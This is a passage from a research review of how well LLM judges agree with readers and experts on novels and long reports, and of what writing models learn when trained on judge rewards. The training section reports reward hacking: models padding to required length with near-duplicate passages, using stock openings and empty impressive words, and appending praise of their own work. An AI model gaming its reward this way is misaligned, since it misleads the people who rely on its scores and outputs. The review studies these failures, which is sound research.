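Unlike a summary, a novel has no source to check it against. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) used ratings from ordinary readers as the standard. Its dataset, LongStoryEval, covers 600 novels published in 2024 or January 2025, with an average length of 121,000 tokens and a maximum of 397,000. It includes each novel's average rating on the review site Goodreads and about 340,000 individual reviews in total.

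They sorted the qualities that reviewers mentioned into eight criteria. Five concern the book itself: plot and structure, characters, writing, world-building, and themes. The others concern the reader's experience: emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met expectations. Six general models then scored 150 of the novels on each criterion and overall, using three ways of reading:

- **Chapter averaging:** The model scores each chapter after reading it and a summary of the plot so far. The book's score is the average over all chapters.
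- **Running verdict:** The model reads the chapters in order and revises its review and scores after each one.
- **Judging from a summary:** A model first condenses the novel into a plot summary, an analysis of the characters and some excerpts. The judge reads only these.

Yang and Jin also had two models read whole novels in a single pass, using only books that fit in 128,000 tokens. The table shows Kendall's correlation between the overall scores and readers' ratings. This is the share of pairs of books that the judge ranks in the same order as readers, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order.

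| Way of reading | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book in one pass | 0.055 | 0.048 | not tested |
| Chapter averaging | 0.152 | 0.151 | 0.128 |
| Running verdict | 0.109 | 0.116 | 0.088 |
| Judging from a summary | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.119 |

All these correlations are low. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.152 means that GPT-4o ranked 57.6% of pairs in the same order as readers did, compared with 50% for guessing. With one pass over the whole book, the figure was about 53%.

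Some of the differences may be due to chance. If a judge's scores had nothing to do with the ratings, its correlation over 150 books would still typically be about 0.055 away from zero. The one-pass results are therefore consistent with no agreement, and they come from a different, smaller set of books. The gap between chapter averaging and summaries is too small to matter. The running verdict did worse than chapter averaging with all six models, which is better evidence of a real difference, although all six judged the same 150 books.

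Goodreads ratings are also hard to predict. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) concludes that LLM judges agree well with people when they rank story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on single stories. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's scores for 200 short stories had an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 with human ratings, about the same as one person's correlation with the others (0.40). For normally distributed scores, a Spearman correlation of 0.44 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.3, twice the best result for a general model on novels. Length may explain part of the gap, but the judges, the criteria and the kinds of story also differ.

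The judge that agreed best with readers about novels was NovelCritique, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that Yang and Jin trained on 176,000 reviews of the other 450 books. It scored 0.277, agreeing with readers on 64% of pairs. It reads summaries instead of the full novels. It also receives the title, genre and premise, so it may have learned which kinds of book Goodreads users rate highly. Testing a version that receives only the title, genre and premise would show how much the summaries contribute.

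### Which criteria predict the ratings

Yang and Jin also correlated the models' score for each criterion with readers' overall ratings. With chapter averaging, the mean correlation across the six models was 0.15 for plot, 0.13 for characters, 0.11 for themes, 0.06 for world-building and 0.05 for writing. The plot score predicted the ratings slightly better than the models' overall score did (0.13). Among the criteria about the reader's experience, meeting expectations had the highest mean correlation, at 0.14.

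Yang and Jin conclude that plot and characters influence readers most, and suggest that most published novels are similar in writing quality. But the models may be worse at judging prose than plot, which would weaken the correlation between writing scores and readers' ratings even if readers cared a lot about writing. The result still counts somewhat against the idea that judges' scores for novels are useful only because they reflect sentence quality. If that were true, the writing score should predict ratings at least as well as the plot score.

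Still, a plot score can predict ratings without measuring the plot's structure. A judge could give high plot scores to books with exciting scenes, which readers also enjoy. The study didn't include versions of the books with damaged plots, so the correlations can't show whether the judge was scoring structure or exciting scenes.

### What each way of reading can lose

Averaging chapter scores can understate the effect of one decisive chapter. Suppose a mystery has 40 chapters, and the last one reveals a murderer whom the earlier clues rule out. If the judge notices the contradiction and gives that chapter 1 out of 5 instead of 4, the book's score falls by only 0.075 points, while a reader might take off two stars. The judge may also miss the contradiction, because it has only a plot summary of the first 39 chapters, which may omit the clues.

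In principle, a running verdict avoids the averaging problem, because the judge can revise the entire verdict after the last chapter. However, the judge has to interpret each new chapter and, in the same step, decide how it affects the earlier verdict. Yang and Jin think this is too much for weaker models and that small inconsistencies build up over many updates. Early chapters may also lose influence. If each update kept 90% of the old score, the first chapter's score would determine less than 2% of the final score after 40 chapters.

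Reading step by step seems to work better for narrower questions. The judges in *When Stories Evolve* checked each step of a story for contradictions. To report one, they had to name the earlier fact and the conflicting claim, and explain why both couldn't be true. The majority verdict of three judges matched human labels 85.7% of the time.

Judging a novel from a summary can hide its faults. The model that writes the summary may leave out a contradiction or fill a plot gap with a motive the novel never gives. The summary also loses the pacing, since an uneventful chapter may take up only one clause. Deng and colleagues found that models' answers to questions about a novel included 76% to 95% of the main themes of the relevant passage, but only 11% to 38% of the fine details.

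Yet when Yang and Jin replaced GPT-4o's summaries with ones from the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini, agreement with readers did not fall significantly, and more detailed summaries helped only slightly. The judges may therefore have relied mostly on broad features of the story that any decent summary preserves. Judging by those features can produce scores that correlate weakly with readers' ratings, but it wouldn't catch the impossible murderer.

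Newer models can take very accurate notes. In *CSWBench* (2026), a model records facts about the characters, relationships and world of a long narrative before a judge scores the narrative's quality. Human auditors checked 8,209 of these facts from 36 narratives and found that 98.4% were accurate. Of the facts that belonged at a particular point in the story, 99.3% were placed correctly. This should reduce the risk of a judge working from a false account of the story. But the auditors checked only the facts in the notes, so the audit doesn't show whether the notes left out important ones.

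### Whether newer models can judge the whole book

Yang and Jin found that models given the whole book at once wrote generic critiques, even when asked to summarise it first. In principle, this method should be the best because the judge gets the full text, but Yang and Jin recommend chapter averaging or judging from a summary until models improve a lot. The models they tested all date from before 2025. Several current models accept more than 500,000 tokens, enough for every novel in the dataset, but no published study seems to have repeated the whole-book test with them.

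The indirect evidence is mixed. Given the whole book, Claude 3 Opus checked claims better than GPT-4 Turbo did, so stronger models can make better use of a long text. But GPT-5 found only 52% of the inconsistencies that experts had planted in non-fiction books. Hicke and colleagues used only models that could take in more than 500,000 tokens, and these still gave endings more weight than people did. For their measurements, the researchers gave the matching model one chapter at a time because they worried that a full novel would trigger the failures they were studying.

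Repeating the one-pass test would show whether agreement with readers has improved, but ratings alone can't establish that a judge follows the whole plot. A better test would be to change one early clue so that it rules out the murderer, leave the ending as it is, and check whether the novel's overall score falls more than it does after a harmless change in the same chapter.

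## Agreement with expert readers on long documents

Goodreads ratings reflect many different tastes, so a judge could read a novel carefully and still fail to predict them. For research reports and scientific surveys, researchers can recruit readers who know the subject and check how often a judge agrees with them. Agreement ranges from little better than chance to about the level found between two experts. Much of this variation seems to come from how researchers measure agreement and what they show the experts.

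### LongJudgeBench

Chen and colleagues assembled LongJudgeBench from six datasets. Its texts average 9,250 tokens, compared with 94 to 446 in seven earlier benchmarks for judges. Many come from deep research systems, which search the web and write a long report with citations. People supplied or checked all of the labels in LongJudgeBench, whereas LLM judges supplied most of those in Long-form RewardBench. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy of all the judges tested.

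| Dataset | Texts | Mean length (tokens) | What people judged | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports in Chinese | 18,013 | comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following, readability | 64.6% |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports in Chinese and English | 10,131 | logical structure, presentation, bias | 44.6% |
| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer science research | 28,758 | structure and content, separately | 56.5% and 53.8% |
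| WritingPreferenceBench | 526 pieces of creative and practical writing | 3,509 | creativity, style, emotional resonance | 57.8% |
| VerifyBench | 316 answers with long reasoning | 3,053 | whether the final answer is correct | 67.4% |
| MA | 120 reviews of medical studies | 4,764 | insight | 49.8% |

For VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of answers that the judge correctly labels as right or wrong. For the other datasets, it is the share of pairs of texts on the same task that the judge ranks in the same order as the experts did.

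Chen and colleagues tested seven models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of eight judges. Each judged with no aid, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both a rubric and a reference. The 32 combinations averaged 56.4% agreement, which Chen and colleagues describe as only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Only 12 exceeded 60%, and the best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.4%.

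But 50% is not a reliable chance level here because, as in Long-form RewardBench, ties usually count as errors. A judge that gives two reports the same score is marked correct only if the experts also tied them. Failed outputs also count as errors, for instance when the prompt is too long for the model or the model refuses to score a report about criminal law.

This matters most for RealDeepResearch, which has 16 reports per task and so many chances for ties. With no aid, Qwen3-32B (without extended reasoning) put only 39% of the pairs in the experts' order. Yet its scores had a positive Kendall correlation of 0.27 with the experts', so it generally got more pairs right than it reversed. If it reversed fewer than 39%, ties and failed outputs must account for at least a fifth of the pairs. The dataset's average of 44.6% therefore shows that judges often fail to distinguish between reports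 that people can tell apart, not that they do worse than guessing on logical structure and presentation.

### What rubrics and references added

Average accuracy was 53.3% with no aid, 55.7% with a rubric, 58.7% with a reference and 57.9% with both. These averages aren't quite comparable, because the last two exclude WritingPreferenceBench, which has no references. On the datasets included in all four settings, a reference raised accuracy from 52.6% to 58.7%.

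About three-quarters of that gain came from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer and accuracy rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. Elsewhere, a reference raised the average only from 52.2% to 54.1%. References therefore mostly saved the judges from having to solve a problem themselves, and helped them much less to assess a long document.

Rubrics helped most with research reports, raising accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8% on DeepResearch Bench and from 41.8% to 47.9% on RealDeepResearch. Part of the gain may come from fewer ties, since a weighted total of several criteria is less likely to tie than one overall mark. But the rubrics seem to have improved the rankings too, because the average Spearman correlation with the experts' scores, which depends less on ties, rose from 0.37 to 0.49 on DeepResearch Bench. On survey content and medical reviews, accuracy fell with rubrics.

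### Surveys ranked for structure

Within LongJudgeBench, SurGE's structure ranking comes closest to directly measuring how well judges assess organisation. For each of 41 topics, two doctoral researchers with peer-review experience ranked four surveys by organisation, hierarchy and logical structure. One survey was written by people and three by AI systems. The table shows how often each judge put a pair of surveys in the same order as the experts.

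| Judge | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 71% | 80% | 82% | 50% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 73% | 81% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | 63% | 80% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65% | 74% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 60% | 63% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 39% | 45% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 72% | 31% | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 28% | 42% | 51% |
| Average | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |

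A rubric or a reference alone helped the judges on average, but they did worse with both than with neither. GPT-5.2 was the most extreme case, rising from 42% with neither to 72% with a rubric and falling to 15% with both.

Most of the pairs GPT-5.2 failed to get right in that 15% result must have been ties or failed outputs, not reversals of the experts' ranking. Its correlation with that ranking was close to zero (−0.04), and a random ranking without ties would also have a correlation near zero but would get about half the pairs right. The four surveys on a topic average 115,000 tokens in total before the reference and rubric are added, and Chen and colleagues report that adding both made prompts too long for some models. With the reference alone, GPT-5.2's correlation was −0.29, which does indicate real disagreement with the experts.

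Ties also distort the comparison between judges. Qwen3-32B with a rubric ordered only 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 82% for Qwen3-Max with a reference, but Qwen3-32B's Kendall correlation with the experts was slightly higher, at 0.67 against 0.64. Qwen3-32B seems to have scored many surveys as ties and reversed the experts' order on few pairs, while Qwen3-Max seems to have ranked nearly every pair and reversed almost a fifth of them.

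Even a score of 82% is weak evidence that a judge assesses organisation, because the surveys differ so much in length. The human-written surveys average about 23,400 tokens, those from the two more elaborate AI systems 42,400 and 47,000, and those from the simplest system only 2,200. Three of the six pairs on each topic include this very short survey. If the experts always ranked it last, a judge could score 75% by picking the longer survey in those three pairs and guessing on the rest. Only 4 of the 32 combinations scored higher than that, and with 41 topics, a lead of a few points could be chance.

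### Whether longer documents are harder to judge

Chen and colleagues also divided each dataset into quarters by length and compared the accuracy of four of the stronger judges, working without aids, across the quarters. Accuracy generally fell with length on half of the datasets (RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench). On DeepResearch Bench, it peaked in the second quarter. Some judges did better on longer creative writing, and the medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

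The decline on SurGE may come from harder pairs rather than longer texts. The researchers sorted pairs by the average length of the two surveys, so the shorter half must consist mostly of pairs that include the 2,200-token survey. These are probably the easiest pairs, however well the judge handles long documents. In the longer half, the judge has to choose between two full surveys. Measuring the effect of length would require pairs of different lengths whose surveys are equally hard to tell apart.

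In two cases, the judge seems to have given high scores for breadth to reports that didn't answer the user's question. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the software's commands and related tools at length but included only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 and people scored it 5.87. In the other case, a 14,000-token report described a different streaming technology from the one the user had asked about. The judge scored it 8.85 and people scored it 5.37.

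In the first case, nearly every passage may be accurate and well written, but too little of the report addresses the question, and a reader has to consider the whole text to notice that. But Chen and colleagues chose these cases as examples of failure, and general leniency may explain some of the gap. If Qwen3-Max gave most reports about a 9, its score of 9.26 for this one would not be unusually high.

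### Writing matched for length and grammar

WritingPreferenceBench (2025) removes some of the easiest cues for choosing between two responses. Ying and colleagues discarded responses with objective defects and paired the rest so that both responses in each pair were grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours, then scored the responses for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The benchmark includes only pairs for which at least two of three evaluators preferred the same response and the scores differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3.

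LongJudgeBench uses 263 of these pairs and shows each to the judge in both orders. There are no expert ties, so 50% is much closer to chance than in the other datasets. Without a rubric, the judges scored between 51% and 64%, averaging 57.7%. With a rubric, they averaged 57.8%.

These low scores could mean that judges rely elsewhere on length and correctness, which this benchmark holds equal. They could also mean that preferences in creative writing are hard to predict, since a third evaluator could disagree with the label. The result is only loosely related to global structure, because a reader can often judge style from a single paragraph and half of the pieces are shorter than about 2,200 tokens.

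Many verdicts depended on which text came first. GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 79% of the writing pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 62%, GPT-5.2 for 46% and Kimi-K2.6 for 11%. On the medical reviews, this rate ranged from 21% to 56%.

Consistency did not make a judge more accurate, though. Kimi-K2.6 agreed with the evaluators 56% of the time, and the much less consistent DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58%. When a judge picks the same position in both orders, it is right in exactly one of them, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%. Assuming that the judges declared no ties, DeepSeek-V4-Flash must have agreed with the evaluators on about 72% of the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders, and Kimi-K2.6 on about 57%.

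### Studies with higher agreement

Other studies report that judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey*, built a system that writes scientific surveys and compared an LLM judge's preferences with those of human experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

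The judge's kappa with the experts averaged 0.646, while the experts' kappa with each other averaged 0.696. If chance agreement were 50%, raw agreement would be about 82% and 85%. Replacing one expert with the judge hardly reduced the panel's overall agreement, whereas replacing one with a random rater reduced it greatly.

However, some of the study's comparisons were easy. Experts preferred DeepSurvey's output to human-written surveys for depth every time. The study's judge also gave the five AI systems similar average scores for organisation, between 8.1 and 8.9 out of 10, although one of them scored only 2.6 for comprehensiveness and 1.4 for relevance. Under an older set of instructions, with scores from 1 to 5, both systems that Yang and colleagues tested received the maximum for structure. A judge can therefore agree strongly with experts on overall preferences even when its structure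 scores barely vary.

An LLM judge can agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), 50 people with relevant expertise compared pairs of research reports written by an automated system. GPT-5.5 matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time.

This doesn't require the judge to be a better reader than the experts. Suppose each expert picks the report that most experts would prefer with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability:

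q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 58% when q is 70%. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would match individual experts 70% of the time, because it would avoid their individual errors. A judge that picked the majority's choice on 80% of pairs would match them 62% of the time. When experts disagree this much, a large difference in how often judges pick the majority's choice produces only a small difference in how often they agree with individual experts.

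The sample was also too small to distinguish a judge that picks the experts' majority choice on 60% of pairs from one that always picks it. It had only ten pairs of reports, with five experts for each, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% agreement runs from 54% to 80%. The first kind of judge would fit the lower end of that interval, and the second would be compatible with the upper part.

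Agreement also tends to rise when researchers tune the judge on the texts they test it on. For *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had three experts score 120 reports, then revised the judge's prompts by hand until its scores on those reports came close to the experts'. Even then, the judge's quality scores differed from the experts' average by 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In their comparison of four commercial systems, average coherence scores ranged only from 3.15 to 3.60. Averaging over 100 reports reduces random error, so the ranking of systems could still be right, but a coherence score for a single report would not be very reliable.

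Fan and colleagues also say that judges often miss repetition when they read a whole report at once. Their system therefore splits a report into paragraphs and asks the judge about one pair at a time, up to 30 pairs. In a 40-paragraph report, that is about 4% of all pairs. Checking that many can estimate how repetitive the report is, but it would miss most individual repetitions.

### Showing raters the verdict

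Raters who see a judge's verdict before giving their own may agree with it more often. To validate the judge in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) prepared a human evaluation of ten reports with 254 criteria. The material for each report included the judge's analysis and score for every criterion. This kind of evaluation measures whether people find the verdicts acceptable, and they may accept verdicts they would not have reached independently.

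In an experiment reported in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts marked the irrelevant passages in research reports. When an LLM judge's answer differed from theirs, the researchers showed them its answer and explanation. The experts insisted on their own answer in only 15% to 17% of these cases. In the rest, they switched to the judge's answer or accepted it as a reasonable alternative. Experts with less specialised knowledge of the question were more likely to switch.

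Suppose a judge and its reviewers would disagree on 30% of criteria if they worked independently. If the reviewers see the judge's verdicts first and object to only 16% of those they would have disagreed with, the audit will show 95% agreement instead of 70%. Some of this increase may be legitimate, since a verdict may reflect something the reviewer missed. But the audit can't distinguish those cases from ones where the reviewer overlooked an error because the judge's explanation was plausible.

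### Narrow criteria

Judges also agree better with people on narrow questions. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 verdicts, each on whether one of 12 research reports covered a specific fact, such as that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the roguelike genre its name. The judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for covered and uncovered facts, was 0.893.

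A single sentence in the report can usually settle such a question, so this is good evidence that the judge can find a fact in a long report, but not that it can assess the report's organisation. The number of verdicts also makes the sample look larger than it is, because they all come from 12 reports.

Narrow verdicts on whether a report covers individual facts can still help to predict an expert's opinion of the whole report. The facts in DRBench Pro form a tree, with a main topic that branches into subtopics and then into details. A simple score counts the facts a report covers. Huang and colleagues use the same verdicts to measure breadth, which is how well the report covers the main branches, and depth, which is how far it follows chains of related facts, and then combine the two. Three experts rated 72 reports for overall quality. The average within-topic Spearman correlation with their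 ratings was 0.597 for the simple count and 0.833 for the combined score.

The experts evidently valued how the covered facts related to one another, which a flat count didn't capture. But the tree describes the structure of the subject, not of the report. Shuffling a report's paragraphs wouldn't change its measured breadth or depth if the judge still found the same facts, just as reordering true statements doesn't change a factuality score.

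### How much experts disagree

Hwang and colleagues provide the most detailed examination of what agreement figures mean for research reports. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions, and asked five experts to rank reports three at a time. Two experts ranked each set, and each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. The experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs of reports, and the benchmark's LLM judge matched them on 51.6%. Where the experts agreed with each other, the judge matched them on 62.4% of pairs.

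Ties are a problem here too, because the 55.0% counts a pair as a disagreement if only one expert declared a tie. The paper reports that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for such cases. That can't be right as described, because even half credit for every disagreement would raise agreement only to 77.5%. Still, many of the disagreements must have been between a slight preference and none.

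As with machine-written stories, the judge agreed with experts more closely on whole systems than on single texts. The Kendall correlation between judge and experts was 0.40 for the average scores of six report-writing systems and 0.25 for individual reports. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank systems on a benchmark but too unreliable for deciding which of two reports to trust or for rewarding individual texts during training.

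Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When the researchers kept only three systems of clearly different quality, agreement rose substantially, both among the experts and between them and the judge. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. In the benchmarks that Hwang and colleagues reviewed, the judge agreed with experts 50% of the time in OpenScholar (experts agreed with each other 68% of the time), 71% in DeepResearch Bench (experts 68%) and 75% in ResearchQA (experts 84%).

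Some of the disagreement came from asking the judge and the experts different questions. The judge's score for covering the necessary points matched the experts' overall preferences on only about 25% of pairs, but matched their ratings of coverage on about 60%. The experts also differed from each other. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another cared more about whether citations supported the claims, so a judge with one fixed standard can't match both.

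The judge did not agree more often with more specialised experts. It matched experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs when they assessed reports on questions near their own field, and on 57.3% of 75 pairs when they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges resemble a general researcher more than a specialist, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be chance.

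Using newer or larger judges made little difference. Six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the experts' preferences on 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs. Their scores correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.73 to 0.92. The shared scoring procedure explains part of this similarity, but agreement among several LLM judges is still poor evidence that experts would agree with them.

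### Why agreement cannot reveal the cues

ScholarQA-CS2 also shows unusually clearly that a score can agree with experts without assessing organisation. Its overall score matched the experts nearly as often as they matched each other. That score is the average of four measures: how many necessary points a report covers, how many of its paragraphs are relevant, and two checks on its citations. The list of necessary points covers only content, not structure, clarity or formatting, so moving a report's conclusion to page 2 should have almost no effect on the score.

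The experts may still have cared about organisation, if the reports that covered more were also better organised. Or the reports may all have been organised well enough that the experts ranked them on other qualities. The agreement figure is consistent with both cases.

Experts can also respond to surface features. Hwang and colleagues converted all reports to a common format before showing them to the experts, who ranked reports from one system, Elicit, consistently lower than the judge did. The researchers suspect that the conversion spoiled Elicit's intended presentation. If so, a judge that shared the experts' sensitivity to presentation would have agreed with them more without assessing the reports any better.

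Comparing reports that differ in known ways would be more informative, and RealDeepResearch already contains some. Chen and colleagues used four styles of prompt for each task, one of which introduced superficial signs of authority and hidden logical flaws. The published accuracy figures combine all four styles, but comparing the 160 reports written from the misleading prompts with the same systems' other reports on the same tasks could show whether experts lower their scores for the flawed reasoning more than LLM judges do.

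## What models learn when judges reward their long writing

Agreement figures show how judges rate existing texts. Training provides a different kind of evidence, because the writing model should get better at whatever the judge's score measures. If a fault is still common in high-scoring texts, the score may not penalise it.

### Other reasons a fault can survive training

Many of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several texts for the same prompt, a judge scores them, and the algorithm turns each score into an advantage:

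advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative one less likely. A fault could persist even if the judge penalises it.

One possible reason is weak exploration, since training can only favour texts that the model produces. If one story in 50 is free of contradictions, a group of eight includes such a story only 15% of the time. The model may also be too small to keep track of a long text, however strong the incentive.

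A third possibility is that one score for thousands of words doesn't show which passages raised or lowered it. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem. If a report's score is the sum of T section scores that vary equally and independently, each section accounts for only 1/T of the variation in the total. With six sections, the correlation between one section's quality and the total is about 0.41, so training often discourages a good section because the rest of the report was bad.

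To help separate these explanations, researchers could repair the fault by hand and score the text again with the training judge. If the score doesn't rise, the judge wasn't rewarding the model for avoiding the fault. None of the studies below seems to report this test.

### LongWriter-Zero

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters to write outputs of up to 14,000 tokens. They used three rewards:

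- **Length:** Another model predicts a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words. A text within the range scores 1, and a shorter one scores its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words would score 0.5. The score also falls if the text is too long.
- **Writing quality:** A reward model trained on human preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula gives the whole text one score. It is meant to capture fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
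- **Format:** This reward checks that the output has one planning section followed by one answer, and it penalises repeated content.

The researchers calculate a separate advantage for each of the three rewards and average them, so that no reward dominates just because its scores vary more. Coherence therefore affects training mainly through the writing-quality score, which has a weight of one third, and the formula does not set how much of that score depends on coherence.

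The trained model scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, about the same as the much larger Qwen3-235B (8.68). On Arena-Write, the researchers' own benchmark, its Elo rating was 1447, compared with 1343 for the next best models. On the usual Elo scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 65% of comparisons with them.

These two results are not fully independent of the training reward. The Arena-Write judge is Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which the researchers built their writing-quality reward, and the WritingBench judge is a smaller model from the same family. GPT-4.1, an outside judge, also preferred LongWriter-Zero to six other models, with win rates from 62% to 98%. Three human annotators compared it with two of those models and generally preferred it too, though with more ties. But both evaluations measured overall quality. GPT-4.1's instructions covered relevance, writing quality,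 creativity, detail and tone, and did not mention organisation or contradictions.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, found less favourable results for LongWriter-Zero. It scored below GPT-4o on all three of their benchmarks, with the largest gap in creative writing (61.1 against 80.5 out of 100). One of the three was WritingBench, on which Wu and colleagues had found LongWriter-Zero clearly ahead of GPT-4o. Differences in judges or settings may explain why the two results disagree.

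Wu and colleagues also report three ways in which the model exploited its rewards:

- It used stock openings, such as "Early morning", that reliably scored well.
- It reached the required length by repeating passages with small changes that the repetition check missed.
- It added sophisticated-sounding words that the writing-quality reward favoured, even when they contributed nothing.

Stronger checks reduced these habits without eliminating them. Stock openings and impressive words are visible within a single passage, but a judge can only catch near-duplicate passages by comparing them, because each can read well on its own. The researchers call for rewards that are more sensitive to discourse, the way the parts of a text connect.

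One of the paper's sample outputs contains a contradiction. A user asked for a 400-word ghost story with "clear logic". In the first paragraph, the narrator remembers being rocked to sleep by their mother. In the second, the mother died giving birth to the narrator. The model's plan had included both the death in childbirth and a reminder to check for logical inconsistencies.

This is only one story, and the paper doesn't give its reward, so we can't tell whether the judge missed the contradiction. The story would suit the repair test well, because changing the mother in the first paragraph to a grandmother would fix the contradiction and alter almost nothing else.

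### Pairwise judges and rubrics

Lei and colleagues had their judge, Qwen-Plus, compare each whole text the model wrote with a reference text. The model earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and after a win, a stronger reference replaced the old one. In a separate check, the judge agreed with people 75% of the time. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the three benchmarks from 82.2 to 84.5. The benchmarks again measure overall quality, so the gain could have come from better organisation, better sentences or both.

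Pairwise judging may reward padding less than scoring texts one at a time does. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared a model trained with a reward model that scores single texts with a model trained by a pairwise judge. The first learned to append explanations and praise of its own work. These additions had an average length of 417, about 22% of the average response, compared with 58 for the pairwise version. The two models also used different training algorithms, so the type of judge may not explain the whole difference.

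*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found a similar pattern with rubrics. Training a small model directly on rubric scores raised its repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6 (lower is better), while a method with pairwise rewards and gradually changing tasks lowered it to 7.5. The model trained directly on rubric scores also put stray symbols into its stories, including a meaningless string in place of the length of time a reporter had covered small-town oddities.

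A reader can spot that string within one sentence, yet training did not remove it. Judges used in training can therefore miss local faults too, so a fault that remains after training does not necessarily show that the judge ignores global structure in particular.

Rubrics are also common in training models to write research reports. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge marks each rubric item 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is a weighted score over all the items. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases half of the reward on such a score and the rest on format (20%), citations (20%) and the use of search tools (10%). The format reward checks for the expected output markers, which have little to do with how the report is organised.

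The judge receives the whole report in these methods, but if every rubric item is about content, as in ScholarQA-CS2, the score doesn't measure organisation. This limitation comes from the choice of items, not from rubrics themselves, because a rubric could include an item on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each question. Models trained with these rubrics as rewards scored higher on every dimension of DeepResearch Bench than models trained with general rubrics or rubrics written by GPT-5. However, the benchmark has no separate score for organisation.

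*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) rewards structure more directly. One of its rewards scores the outline, including whether topics and subtopics are in a logical order, and another scores the overall quality of the finished report. Scoring the outline could discourage a misplaced recommendation, but it can't prevent the reversed ridership figure on page 9 because an outline doesn't contain such details.

### Rewards based on discourse structure

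Researchers tried to reward structure long before current language models. In *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018) trained a reward to recognise sentence order, as an approximation of discourse structure. They report that training with this reward produced more coherent and less repetitive text than standard training or commonly used rewards. But as with the shuffle test, a model can learn a lot about sentence order from the links between neighbouring sentences.

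Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Align to Structure*, tested two newer rewards on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For the first, a 72-billion-parameter LLM judge reads the whole essay and scores its logical flow, hierarchical organisation and balance from 0 to 5, and the average is the reward. On essays by high school students, the judge's scores for coherence and organisation correlated with human scores at only 0.47 and 0.44. After training with this reward, the model used more section headings and more connecting words, such as "therefore" and "moreover". Kim and colleagues also saw better logical progression, but this was their own qualitative impression.

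The second reward uses a program that divides a text into short units and links them in a tree by relations such as cause or contrast. A classifier then uses recurring patterns in these trees, along with the text itself, to estimate how likely it is that a person rather than an AI wrote the essay, and the reward rises with that likelihood.

Kim and colleagues describe these patterns as global, but the program can only process about 400 to 512 tokens at a time. It divides longer essays into chunks, builds trees for each chunk separately, and pools the patterns. The trees contain no relations between chunks, and swapping two chunks doesn't change the pooled patterns, which are the part of the reward explicitly about structure. The classifier might still detect the swap because its input also includes the text.

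The two rewards' scores had little or no correlation, so either at least one measures structure poorly or they measure very different aspects of it. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, compared 700-token essays and generally preferred those from the structure-trained models to those from the original model or a model trained with a general reward model. It judged overall quality, and the researchers did not ask people to evaluate the essays.

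One of the sample essays has good signposting but contradicts itself. The prompt asks for an essay against the claim that there is no universal right or wrong. The essay opens by calling that claim "a misguided belief", continues through paragraphs that begin with "Moreover" and "However", and concludes that "there may be no universal right or wrong perspective". The model is small, so the contradiction could be due to either its limited capacity or a flaw in the reward.

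### Scoring sections and the relations between them

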